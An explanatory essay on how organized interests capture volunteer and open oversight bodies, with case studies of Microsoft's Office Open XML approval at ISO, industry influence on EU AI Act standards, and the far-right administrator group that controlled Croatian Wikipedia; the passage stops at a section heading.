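# How Organized Interests Gradually Capture Volunteer and Crowdsourced Oversight Bodies

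## What it means to capture an open body

An open body is a group that has minimal or no requirements for joining and whose decisions other people rely on as a check. The volunteer communities that run Wikipedia are open bodies, as are many committees that approve technical standards. Capture happens when an organized interest (a company, state, political group or other coordinated party with a stake in the outcome) gains lasting control of the body's decisions, contrary to the body's purpose.

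Few of these groups call themselves overseers, but they do oversee, because other people act on what they approve without checking it again. When a standards committee approves a file format, governments and companies buy software based on that approval. The maintainer of an open-source project, who can accept changes to the code and publish new versions, decides what will run on the machines of people who have never heard of the project. Paid labellers judge which of two AI answers is better, and developers use these judgements, called preference data, to train and rank models. On the social network X, volunteer raters decide which Community Notes, short corrections written by users, appear under a post. YouTube relies on Wikipedia's volunteer editors when it links viewers of flat-earth videos to the English Wikipedia article on the subject. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*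 (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) calls this arrangement remarkable, given that anyone can edit Wikipedia.

### Telling capture from other trouble

The term "capture" comes from the study of government, where "regulatory capture" means that an industry has gained control of the agency that is supposed to police it. Two Harvard scholars, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, were annoyed by loose use of the term and wrote a strict definition. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes them as requiring that regulation be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This excludes a single bad decision or one that just happens to suit a company. In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, applied the idea to volunteer projects when it described the Croatian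 edition as a case of "project capture".

Vandalism differs from capture because it damages the content but leaves the rules and officers in place, and other editors undo the damage. The same is true of most hoaxes. A one-off attack may do more harm in a day than a capture does in a year, but the members still make the decisions afterward. Sockpuppets, which are multiple accounts that one person or group runs and presents as independent people, can be used for any of these purposes, so finding them does not show which one is under way.

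Legitimate participation is hard to distinguish from capture. A standards committee without company-employed engineers would have little expertise. Many open-source maintainers work for firms that use their code, and people who edit articles about their own country's history usually have views about it. Open bodies invite people to argue for the outcomes they want, so having a stake in a decision does not by itself amount to capture.

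One of three tests that help identify capture is whether anybody is hiding coordination or affiliation. If sixty employees say whom they work for, the other members can take that into account, which they can't do if the employees pose as unconnected individuals.

Another test is whether the decisions depart from the body's stated purpose. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter concedes that "the public interest" is hard to define and suggests looking instead at the purposes that legislators wrote into the statute. For an open body, the charter or core policies can be used in the same way. Showing that someone gained from a decision is not enough, because a decision can serve its purpose and still enrich someone. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays an example from the economist Sam Peltzman: the American rules that make companies prove new drugs safe and effective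 may benefit the public on balance, but they also favour large firms, which can bear the cost more easily than small ones.

The remaining test is whether members have lost the means to remove those in control. It matters most because that loss makes control last. Wikipedia has four editions in the closely related languages of Croatia, Serbia and Bosnia, and Kharazian and colleagues report some degree of nationalist bias in all of them. But one group took over decision-making, dispute resolution and the process of holding members to account only on the Croatian edition. The other three still had working institutions through which members could contest the bias.

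No single test can establish whether a body has been captured. People sometimes coordinate in private over something harmless, and a committee can drift from its charter through incompetence. Linux and Ubuntu, two of the best-known open-source projects, have had leaders with the half-joking title "benevolent dictator for life", but the title doesn't imply that an outside party controls either project. A company that fills every seat, skews decisions in its favour and blocks its own removal has captured the body even if it does so openly.

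A claim of capture also needs stronger evidence than an anecdote. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that scholars and commentators diagnose capture far too readily. One example is a letter from 1892 in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, because the commission would in time come to share the railroads' view. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one interested observer predicted they would.

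### Why open bodies are exposed

Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, gave the standard account of why a few people with a lot at stake often beat many people with a little. Members of a large group share the benefit of success whether or not they helped, and one person's help makes no noticeable difference. A self-interested member therefore doesn't contribute, even if everyone agrees on the goal. Large groups act only when members are coerced or separately rewarded for taking part. In a small group, each member's share of the gain can be large enough to be worth the effort.

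Olson used labour unions as an example. In the union branches that one study covered, attendance at meetings was frequently below 5%, yet when American law required ballots on compulsory membership, more than 90% of workers voted for it. Olson thought the two results were consistent, because each worker wanted full meetings and a strong union but had no reason to give up an evening. Many trade associations, by contrast, were small. Of 421 in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Olson thought such groups had outsized power over questions peculiar to their own industry but no special advantage on broad national ones, where other large organizations oppose them. This is a problem for open bodies because most of their decisions are narrow, such as a clause in a specification, a change to a code library, or the wording of an article.

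Gunnar Trumbull has argued against Olson's theory that weak, diffuse groups can hold a political advantage of their own, as Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) reports. Wikipedia is a more awkward counterexample, since on a strict reading of Olson hardly anyone should write an encyclopedia for strangers. Olson did say in a footnote that the theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic bodies. The theory probably still supports a smaller claim, that people volunteer for work they enjoy or believe in, which seldom includes board elections and procedural votes.

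A large membership offers almost no protection against capture if few members vote. Suppose a body has 2,000 members, of whom 60 vote, and decides by simple majority. If 61 newcomers join and all vote the same way, they win every vote, even against 60 united opponents, though they make up only about 3% of the enlarged membership. Bringing in many new members shortly before a decision in order to win it is called packing. If half of the existing members voted, packing would take 1,001 newcomers, about a third of the enlarged body. With only 60 existing members voting, a two-thirds rule would raise the number of newcomers needed from 61 to just 120.

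But the newcomers would lose by 62 to 61 if just two more of the 1,940 absent members turned up to vote against them. Packing on this scale works only while the absent members don't know they are needed, which is one reason to take hidden coordination seriously.

Something close to this happened at the OpenStreetMap Foundation, the nonprofit that supports a volunteer-made map of the world. According to the foundation's *100 new OSMF membership accounts on 2018.11.15*, 100 accounts joined on the last day to qualify for a vote in the 2018 board election, when there were about 1,040 members. A board candidate noted on OpenStreetMap (2018) that joining cost £15 and took four minutes, and that members had cast 489 ballots in the previous election. The foundation linked the accounts to a company, GlobalLogic, and its page records that the memberships were withdrawn. In a summary on OpenStreetMap,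 an investigator called the sign-ups an "orchestrated, directed campaign". The investigators did not know the motive but strongly suspected an attempt to influence the election. At the previous election's turnout, 100 extra ballots would have been about 17% of the total, which could tip a close race but is far from enough to win every vote.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler examined what organized interests gain from government. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry may want subsidies, barriers to new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products, or fixed prices. Voters could refuse, but following and voting on every such issue would take far too much time and effort. They therefore leave wide discretion to representatives, whom a concentrated industry has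 the resources to court. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were tighter where railroads ran shorter hauls, which is where trucks competed with them most.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and they summarize criticisms of it. One is that his phrase "as a rule" claims too much. Within about a decade the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that industries acquire regulation as a barrier and keep it. Another is that the truck figures can be explained without capture, because thinly populated states tend to have long rail hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. Moss and Carpenter now describe capture as "neither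 absolute nor uni-dimensional", meaning that it varies in degree and takes several forms.

Stigler's account needs one change to fit open bodies, which mostly can't coerce people as governments can. An open body is worth capturing because people trust its approval, and that trust shrinks once they learn who is behind the approval. A party that captures a crowd of raters therefore has more reason to hide it than an industry that captures a regulator, which can keep much of the benefit after the capture is widely known.

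The danger can come from a body's earliest members as well as from newcomers and outsiders. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that as voluntary organizations grow, a few early members come to monopolize power and their interests drift away from everyone else's. Shaw and Hill, in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), tested this on wikis, websites that their readers can edit. They started with 76,473 wikis on Wikia, a commercial host, and kept the 1% with the most contributors. After removing faulty records, they followed 683 of these wikis week by week.

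Shaw and Hill made three predictions about growing wikis, and the data supported all three. New administrators became rarer. When a wiki had about 2.7 times as many registered contributors, other things equal, its odds of adding an administrator in a given week were 19% lower. Administrators also made a larger share of the edits to the pages where a wiki sets its policies. Finally, they undid more edits by experienced contributors, whose earlier work the community had mostly accepted. Shaw and Hill interpreted this as a sign that the leaders' interests had diverged from the members'. On Seattle Wiki, one of the sites, the number of contributors rose steadily until 2010, but nobody became an administrator after late 2005.

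The direction of these results is clearer than their importance. Shaw and Hill concede that the effects on policy editing and on undone edits amount to fractions of an edit per week. Their accepted manuscript gives increases of 3% and 5% for each 1% growth in accounts, but the coefficients in its table imply about 0.03% and 0.05%. Some of the wikis also stayed fairly democratic. Konieczny's *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009) traced how Wikipedia's policy on verifiable sources evolved and found many factors that prevent or slow oligarchy on the site. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) described the question of oligarchy in open-source software as still unsettled.

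Oligarchy makes a body easier to capture, but it is not itself capture, since a small founding group may serve the body's purpose faithfully for decades. It concentrates the powers to ban, delete and appoint in a small group whose membership rarely changes. An organized interest then has fewer people to win over or replace, and ordinary members have less power to resist.

### Four routes to control

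A group can capture an open body by packing a vote, as in the arithmetic above. Accusations of vote-packing recurred throughout the dispute over Microsoft's Office Open XML format at the standards organization ISO. This method requires many people, but only for a short time. A group can also fill the posts that interpret the rules and discipline members, as happened on Croatian Wikipedia. That takes fewer people but more time, and once the group holds those posts, it can win arguments by removing its opponents.

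Where a body has shrunk to one or two overworked people, there may be no vote to pack or offices to fill, and earning one person's trust is enough. A newcomer gained the right to publish new versions of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, in this way. Control of money or infrastructure is another route, since whoever pays the staff or holds the server passwords can overrule a community without outvoting it. The dispute over RubyGems, the package service for the Ruby programming language, concerns this kind of power, and the parties disagree about whether its use was a capture or a rescue. The routes can also be combined. For example, a group that packs an election can win offices that may come with the server passwords.

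The known examples are a biased sample because they include only captures that somebody discovered. A successful capture leaves the body looking normal, so the record overrepresents captures that were clumsy or caused quarrels, and bodies that keep public logs. Wikipedia stores every edit and open-source projects store every change, so outsiders can reconstruct years of events. Companies that hire labellers usually publish nothing comparable, so a lack of known captures there is weak evidence that none has happened. The over-diagnosis that Carpenter and Moss describe has the opposite effect, adding unproven cases to the list of alleged captures.

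Comparing similar bodies helps a little. Kharazian and colleagues compared Croatian Wikipedia with the Serbian edition, which was roughly similar in size and age and faced similar threats, but seems largely to have avoided capture. Such pairs are scarce, though, and for most open bodies nobody knows how many capture attempts there have been. A body with no record of capture may have good defences, or nobody may have thought it worth capturing.

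## Office Open XML at ISO, 2007–2008

Before 2006, hardly anyone outside the trade had a reason to join SC 34, the committee on document formats at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It usually works on technical languages for describing how documents are structured. Then Microsoft's Office Open XML, the format behind Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, came up for approval. Some governments wanted to buy only software that used open standards, and ISO had approved a competing format, OpenDocument, in 2006. With an ISO standard of its own, Microsoft could meet such requirements without switching to its competitors' format.

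### How the fast track works

Microsoft took the format to Ecma International, an industry association, which approved it in December 2006. Ecma then submitted it to SC 34's parent committee, JTC 1, which ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. On the "fast track", an industry group presents a finished standard as a draft, and countries review it and vote (ISO, 2008). The Office Open XML draft ran to more than 6,000 pages.

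Each country votes through its national body, usually a standards institute. The institute typically consults a committee that companies and other organizations can join, sometimes for a fee. These committees were the open bodies in this case, and ISO let them make their own voting rules. *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures* (2007), an article from EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, describes an open letter in which Geir Isene, the head of a software company, argued that this left the process open to manipulation or corruption.

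A country can belong to JTC 1 as a participating or observing member, and participating members have more weight. To pass, a fast-track draft needs at least two thirds of the votes from participating members to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of the votes from all national bodies, including observers, to be against. Edge (2007), in *OOXML loses a battle*, explains that abstentions are excluded from both calculations.

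When the ballot closed on 2 September 2007, 51 national bodies had voted yes, 18 had voted no and 18 had abstained. Excluding abstentions, 18 of 69 votes, or 26.1%, were against the draft, just over the 25% limit. If one opponent had abstained, the draft would have met that limit exactly, with 17 of 68 votes against. It fell well short of the required support among participating members, where 17 of the 32 that voted yes or no were in favour and 22 were needed.

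The countries also sent in 3,500 comments, which raised just over 1,000 issues, not counting duplicates. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to deal with them. They discussed about a fifth of the changes that Ecma proposed and voted on the rest by form, a method they had agreed on. National bodies then had 30 days to change their votes, and enough did so for the standard to be approved.

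| Test | Needed | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | at least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
| All national bodies against | at most 25% | 26% | 14% |

ISO's explanation that the revisions satisfied enough of the objectors doesn't fit every reversal. Norway's institute switched its vote from no to yes although most of its technical committee wanted to keep the no. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval without success, and ISO published the standard in November 2008.

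### Who joined before the votes

Italy's committee grew the most. Until mid-May 2007 it had five members: IBM, Microsoft, HP, a firm called CEDEO and the Italian OpenOffice group. According to an account quoted in Moody's *Microsoft, OOXML and the ISO*, it later had 83 voters, and a large majority of those who wanted approval without reservation were Microsoft's business partners or had other ties to it. Despite this growth, Italy abstained in September instead of voting for approval.

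In Sweden, more than 20 companies joined the committee just before its vote and voted yes, according to Edge. Joining cost $2,500. A leaked memo showed that a Microsoft employee had offered partner companies "marketing support" and other resources if they joined. The Swedish Standards Institute annulled the vote, but only because one company had voted more than once. The institute had no rule at the time against joining a committee and voting immediately.

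Sweden therefore counted for neither side in September. Edge thinks Sweden would have voted no without the newcomers, in which case the annulment still helped Microsoft. But the annulment didn't change the outcome, because 18 of 70 votes (25.7%) would have been against even if Sweden's yes had stood.

EDRi reports that Switzerland voted yes after many Microsoft partners had joined its committee shortly before the debate. In Portugal, according to an account that Moody quotes, the committee turned away Sun Microsystems, which backed OpenDocument, saying the meeting room had no empty chairs.

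Opponents of the format also joined committees late or tried to. Google and Deutsche Telekom applied to the German committee at the last minute, and it did not let them vote. A company also did not always need many allies on a committee to influence the outcome. The chair of the Dutch committee complained that Microsoft had blocked an almost unanimous decision to approve the format with conditions, and the Netherlands abstained.

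Edge reports that eleven countries also moved from observing to participating status in the two weeks before the September ballot closed. Nine of them voted yes, one voted no and one abstained. Without them, only 8 of 22 participating members would have been in favour, or 36% instead of 53%. The move did not affect the other test, which also counts observers' votes.

Nobody has established who persuaded them. Edge says one can only speculate about Microsoft's part, and Moody considers it likely but not certain. Electronic Frontier Finland, a campaign group, compared the votes with Transparency International's 2006 index of perceived corruption. According to EDRi, it found that countries perceived as more corrupt were more likely to vote for approval without reservation. This is weak evidence of anything improper, because countries that do badly on the index also tend to be poorer and probably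 had fewer specialists who could work through 6,000 pages and write objections.

### How SC 34 stalled

Many countries had also joined SC 34 itself, where they did the clearest damage. Updegrove (2007), in *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34*, counted 23 new members and found that the number of participating members had risen by 11. SC 34 membership is separate from JTC 1 membership, and ISO's two-thirds test counted only JTC 1 members.

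A ballot in SC 34 fails if more than half of the participating members don't respond. The committee now had 38 such members, and its secretariat manager, Ken Holman, said 20 had to reply. On 30 September, he reported that only seven had. No ballot since the influx had drawn enough replies to count, not even one on a liaison with another organization that Holman had to issue three times. Members with no opinion could have abstained, since an abstention counted as a reply. Holman sent weekly reminders and suggested that countries interested only in Office Open XML return to observer status.

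Moody reports that Martin Bryan, who led one of SC 34's working groups, estimated that about 66% of the new members ignored their duty to vote, compared with 50% of all members. Updegrove believed that two of the three most recent ballots would have passed without the new members, while a reader replied that two of the three would have failed anyway. Rick Jelliffe, a document-format specialist involved in the committee's work, looked at 21 countries that had joined since mid-2006 but before the final rush, and found no recorded vote on other drafts by 11 of them. Some had probably joined because of OpenDocument, which would mean that both sides had single-issue members.

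ISO already had a partial remedy. A participating member that persistently fails to vote, and does not respond to a reminder, becomes an observer, according to a rule that readers quoted in the comments on Updegrove's post. But this happens after the damage is done, and it does not cancel the vote that the member joined to cast. Updegrove suggested cancelling that vote retroactively if a late joiner then missed more than half of the ballots over the next three months. A reader pointed out that companies might already be building products on a standard that ISO then had to withdraw.

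### A campaign on each side

Microsoft never denied recruiting people. Tom Robertson, its general manager for interoperability and standards, said that it had "openly encouraged its partners to participate where they have an interest", EDRi reports. He said the Swedish employee's messages to two partner companies were inconsistent with company policy. When SC 34 stalled, a spokesperson said that new members needed time to find the resources for the work and that nobody should discourage them from taking part (Galli, 2007, *Fallout from Office Open XML Vote Continues*).

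This view has some merit. The European Union had asked Microsoft to standardize its document formats, and a committee of five hardly represents Italian industry. Stuart McKee, a Microsoft technology officer, said in 2008 that the company had no standards department and had joined the debate only after others had framed it.

IBM, Sun and Google all supported OpenDocument and stood to gain if governments chose it. IBM had cast the only vote against Microsoft's format among Ecma's 21 members. In February 2007 Microsoft accused IBM of leading a worldwide campaign to persuade national bodies not to consider the format at all. Microsoft also complained that IBM was lobbying governments to require OpenDocument, which would have excluded Microsoft's format from government purchases by law.

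The opponents' commercial motives do not make their objections wrong. Google (2007) objected that reviewers had too little time for a specification of this size, and that undocumented features and links to other Microsoft formats would make it hard for anyone else to implement. Other engineers could check those points. The motives matter more for the accounts of what happened inside the committees, since many of these come from people who wanted the format to fail. Updegrove, who did much to publicize the late upgrades, is a lawyer whose firm represented OASIS, the consortium behind OpenDocument.

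The September ballot fits Olson's point that a small group can lose when other large organizations oppose it. Microsoft could recruit partners in many countries but still lost because companies with comparable resources worked against it. Most SC 34 decisions attract no such opposition.

### Capture of ISO, or of one vote?

The evidence of hidden coordination is strongest in Sweden, where only a leak revealed Microsoft's offer of support. Elsewhere Microsoft recruited more openly, and other members often knew which companies were its partners. Neither Edge nor Moody could show that Microsoft had arranged the late upgrades by whole countries, which would be the most serious form of packing in this case.

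ISO described the standard as "intended to be implemented by multiple applications on multiple platforms". In 2010 Alex Brown, who had chaired the Geneva meeting, complained that Microsoft was not doing its part. Office 2010 did not support the "Strict" version of the format, which the countries had approved for new documents. It used the "Transitional" version, which Brown described as the format they had rejected in 2007. Microsoft replied that its next release would fully support the Strict version. Brown's complaint is a good reason to doubt that approval achieved what the yes voters hoped for, but it concerns Microsoft's products more than ISO's decisions.

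If Microsoft ever controlled the committee, it did not keep that control. Ecma had proposed to maintain the standard itself, but SC 34 took over the work. When the maintenance group met in Copenhagen in June 2009, five of the 16 people present worked for Microsoft, a large share for one company but not a majority. Most of the new members did not vote, which also counts against capture, because anyone who wanted to run SC 34 would have needed their votes.

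The case looks like packing aimed at a single decision. It succeeded in some national committees and failed in others, and the percentages that ISO published for March 2008 do not show whether the draft would have passed without the late joiners. A single decision can still have lasting effects, because a standard stays in force after the people who voted for it have left.

The rules had allowed much of what critics complained about, and they changed less than the critics had hoped. Sweden's institute made the most direct repair by requiring members to take part in the work before they can vote. Germany's institute found no serious breach of the rules but concluded that the fast-track rules needed amending. In late 2008 a JTC 1 working group recommended principles for future meetings on ballot comments that largely matched what delegates had done in Geneva. Updegrove was dismayed and saw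 them as a ratification of that meeting. Britain's High Court had already refused to review the national vote because it saw no arguable breach of procedure.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Committees of this type are now writing the technical standards for the EU AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, for this purpose in 2021. If the European Commission lists one of the committee's standards in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Some of those requirements concern fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination, whereas earlier standards of this kind dealt mostly with product safety.

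*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who said they belonged to JTC 21 or whom others described as members. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

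The Observatory found most of these people by searching LinkedIn, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list and the committee's secretariat did not answer a request for one. There might be a bias in who reports membership online, since consultants have more to gain than trade unionists from advertising such work, but the group saw no reason to expect one. The sample is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. But the Commission accepted the main point, that industry was still the majority, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

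The committee's own count supports the opposite conclusion. Its task group on inclusiveness, which a trade-union representative chairs, sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no response rate, and only members can use the platform that holds the full results.

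The two counts may be closer than they seem. If consultants described themselves as independents, the Observatory's figures would put corporations at 38% and everyone else at 62%. So the dispute may be largely about whom the consultants work for, and they do not have to declare their clients publicly.

National delegations vote on draft standards, but the trade-union, consumer, environmental and small-business groups that the EU pays to take part cannot. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One anonymous expert told the Observatory that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions turned out to "have the same line manager". Experts representing corporate interests make up 56% of the national committee in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands, according to *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*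 (Kroet, 2025).

Unlike the packing of the Swedish vote, this has involved no reported rush of new members before a decision. These companies have taken part for years, and they have not always got their way. Some of them wanted JTC 21 to adopt an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for AI quality management. According to the Observatory, a Microsoft employee had edited it. After a dispute that took up more than a year, the committee agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where European law required. The Commission separately ruled it unsuitable because it addresses risks to an organization rather than to people's health, safety and rights.

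The delays led to a different complaint about control. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in October 2025 the two organizations' boards asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The boards also allowed the committee to skip the final formal vote on a draft if the public consultation went well. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary and said that everyone could still comment. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that leaders of several standards projects objected to the use of handpicked experts and asked for the consensus process back.

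The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management for high-risk AI systems, has since taken effect. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission announced it had listed the standard in the Official Journal. That month the Commission also proposed new rules for standard-setting in general. Their aims include firmer deadlines and wider participation for smaller firms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

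Corporate Europe Observatory had meanwhile complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that applying its advisory groups' strict conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 would shut out AI companies and deprive the committee of needed expertise. That is a fair reason not to exclude people with a stake, but it doesn't explain why their employers should be secret. On 25 November, the Ombudsman found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman noted that the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before accepting it, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. When the Commission replied in February, the committee's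 internal platform showed which national body had appointed each expert, but not who employed them.

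## Croatian Wikipedia, 2011–2020

From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia and used it to promote the views of the country's far right. The group did not need dozens of recruits like those who filled Italy's standards committee in 2007, because Croatian Wikipedia had few regular contributors (in each month of 2014, fewer than two dozen people made more than 100 edits) and the group's positions gave it the power to decide who could take part.

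### Three offices

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, but only a few volunteers can discipline the others. Administrators can delete pages, lock them against changes and block accounts from editing. Bureaucrats can appoint administrators, usually after a vote. Checkusers can look up technical data that the servers keep about each account, including its internet address. They can see when supposedly independent accounts share an address, which helps them detect sockpuppets, the extra accounts that one person runs while posing as several people.

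Administrators, checkusers and bureaucrats can restrain one another only while different people hold those offices. A checkuser can expose an administrator who votes under several names, and a bureaucrat can decline to promote that administrator's friends. If the checkuser and the bureaucrat are also the administrator's friends, nobody on the project can investigate.

These local offices have little oversight above them. Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and each writes and enforces its own policies and chooses its own leaders. Volunteers elect stewards, who serve across all editions and have wider technical powers. Wikimedia Foundation staff rarely intervene in how a single edition runs itself.

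### How one group came to hold them all

Kharazian and colleagues trace the takeover to 2005–2007, when the founders of Croatian Wikipedia became less active and a second generation of administrators replaced them. One editor told them that this generation's leader wanted to "rule Wikipedia". For a time the leader was practically the only active bureaucrat, and people could advance only through personal relationships with the core group.

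The Wikimedia Foundation later concluded that the group appeared to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. The organized interest therefore formed among the project's own volunteers rather than coming from an outside company or state.

A second administrator then set up private channels on Discord and Telegram. A steward told Kharazian and colleagues that this person used the channels to install friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated account data to try to prove innocence. The group also commonly used sockpuppets in administrator elections, and its own checkusers had no reason to expose the sockpuppets.

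Members also began making decisions in the private channels. They presented the agreed position on the site as a united view, so other editors who expected a discussion found the matter already settled. Private conversation among Wikipedia editors is common and sometimes proper, for example when they gather evidence before making a complaint. The steward objected to using it for key decisions that affect the whole project.

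Croatian Wikipedia had no written policy on when administrators could block people, and its administrators blocked critics freely. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Another editor found that administrators watched for edits on LGBT subjects and repeatedly deleted them over technicalities of language or style. Many editors stopped contributing, and some moved to the Serbo-Croatian edition, which one contributor described as a project for "refugees". As editors left, the group had fewer people to outvote, which probably made it easier to keep control.

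The article on Jasenovac shows how the group used this control. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that governed a Nazi puppet state in Croatia from 1941 to 1945 and massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp, but between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave academic counts of the victims no more weight than much lower estimates from people known for denying what happened there.

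The article still looked like an encyclopedia entry, with footnotes. But *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, a 2018 report from OBCT, an Italian centre that covers the Balkans, found that the article's references included no scientific literature and were almost all sensationalist articles from the right-wing press. A reader who checked only that the article had sources would have missed this. Several Croatian historians said that year that they did not consider the site reliable.

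### Why it lasted about a decade

Volunteers complained for years and opened at least three public discussions, called requests for comment, on Meta-Wiki, where all the editions discuss shared business. One was titled "Administrator abuse on the Croatian Wikipedia". Anyone can present evidence in such a discussion, but nobody is required to reach a verdict. According to The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, the Foundation's 2021 report described the "evident failure" of this system to resolve the problem and the lack of an adequate alternative.

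On other Wikipedias, editors who lose confidence in an administrator can often start a local process to remove that person. As late as June 2021, Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators described no such process. It had a general account of the role, a list of past and present administrators, and a quotation from Wikipedia's founder Jimmy Wales discouraging people from treating administrators as all-powerful.

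Outsiders also had trouble judging the dispute. Discussions across Wikipedia's language editions are mostly in English, and few participants could have read Croatian articles closely enough to tell a biased summary from a fair one. The group made this harder by deflecting complaints. According to the Foundation's report, group members played down facts, pointed to faults elsewhere, and discredited or bullied people who raised concerns.

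The Foundation's inaction is harder to explain. OBCT wrote in 2018 that the Foundation had not reacted to warnings. In a mailing-list debate in August 2021, Mike Godwin, a former general counsel of the Foundation, argued that its failure to act a decade earlier did not prove a lack of moral courage, since people were less concerned about disinformation then. Another participant, Andreas, replied with a link to a 2018 news report that Wikipedia was not answering inquiries about the Croatian entries. Godwin's argument is a reasonable defence of the early years, but it is less convincing for the period after 2018, when the regional press was writing about Jasenovac.

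By 2020 many of the administrators had lost their positions, and the worst offenders could no longer edit Wikipedia. The Record credits the Foundation with banning an administrator after an investigation, but Kharazian and colleagues give most of the credit to volunteers. They describe the Foundation's report, which came out in 2021 after the group had lost power, as retrospective.

Recovery has been slow. By July 2022 the edition had basic rules on how administrators should behave, and one long-standing editor said "you can actually work now on Croatian Wikipedia". A blocking policy was still a proposal that October. A newer administrator had little time to write rules because removing vandalism took up so much of it. In mid-2024 about 135 people made at least five edits in a month, no more than did so a decade earlier.

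### Why Serbian Wikipedia held out

The Foundation blamed the capture partly on the 2003 decision to give Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian separate editions. People were more receptive to nationalist arguments in a national edition. But nobody took over the Serbian and Bosnian editions, which came out of the same split.

To find out why, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people between April and October 2022. Five had edited or administered Croatian Wikipedia, and four had done the same on Serbian Wikipedia. Another five worked across editions, as stewards, Foundation staff or members of groups that watch for vandalism, and one mainly edited in English. The researchers used the interviews to derive three factors that affect the risk of capture.

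They call the first of these "perceived value as a target". The Croatian and Serbian editions each reached about four million devices a month, compared with two million for the Serbo-Croatian edition and one million for the Bosnian. Both also had readers to whom a national story would appeal. One editor called the Serbo-Croatian edition "invisible" to most Croatian internet users, because search engines favour the national editions. Perceived value could explain why nobody captured the two smaller editions, but not why Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia fared differently.

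The other two factors, open access to office and formal rules, are meant to explain that difference. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled that the edition initially made anyone who edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. The edition also adopted written rules for appointing and removing administrators and for when they could block people. Voters in its administrator elections must have had an active account for at least three months and made a certain number of recent edits, which limits the influence of sockpuppets and late recruits. Sweden's standards institute adopted a similar requirement after its own vote went wrong.

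| | Croatian Wikipedia | Serbian Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Active editors (monthly average since 2016) | 181 | 318 |
| Devices reached per month | 4 million | 4 million |
| Early route to office | Personal ties to the leading administrators | One month of editing for administrators, two for bureaucrats |
| Written process for removing administrators | None in June 2021 | Yes |
| Written blocking policy | Still a proposal in October 2022 | Yes |

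Wikimedia Serbia, a local nonprofit chapter, also ran outreach and education projects beyond the website. Such chapters do not usually interfere in articles, but they bring in people with other skills, and their public profile makes a takeover easier to notice.

Under the early Serbian practice, a patient group could have won every important office within two months. The practice may still have been safe because Serbian Wikipedia was new and hardly anybody wanted to control it yet. In Kharazian and colleagues' model, a valuable project is at lowest risk of capture if it has both open access to office and formal rules, at medium risk if it has only one, and at highest risk if it has neither.

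Openness may also have helped Serbian Wikipedia by producing a politically mixed set of officers. One editor described the split between liberals and right-wingers as "really like 50-50", and another said that no clan ever dominated. Kharazian and colleagues connect this with *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), in which Shi and colleagues found that politically mixed teams wrote better Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science than teams of like-minded editors. But no rule required an even split, and the balance may have been luck.

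### How much 15 interviews can show

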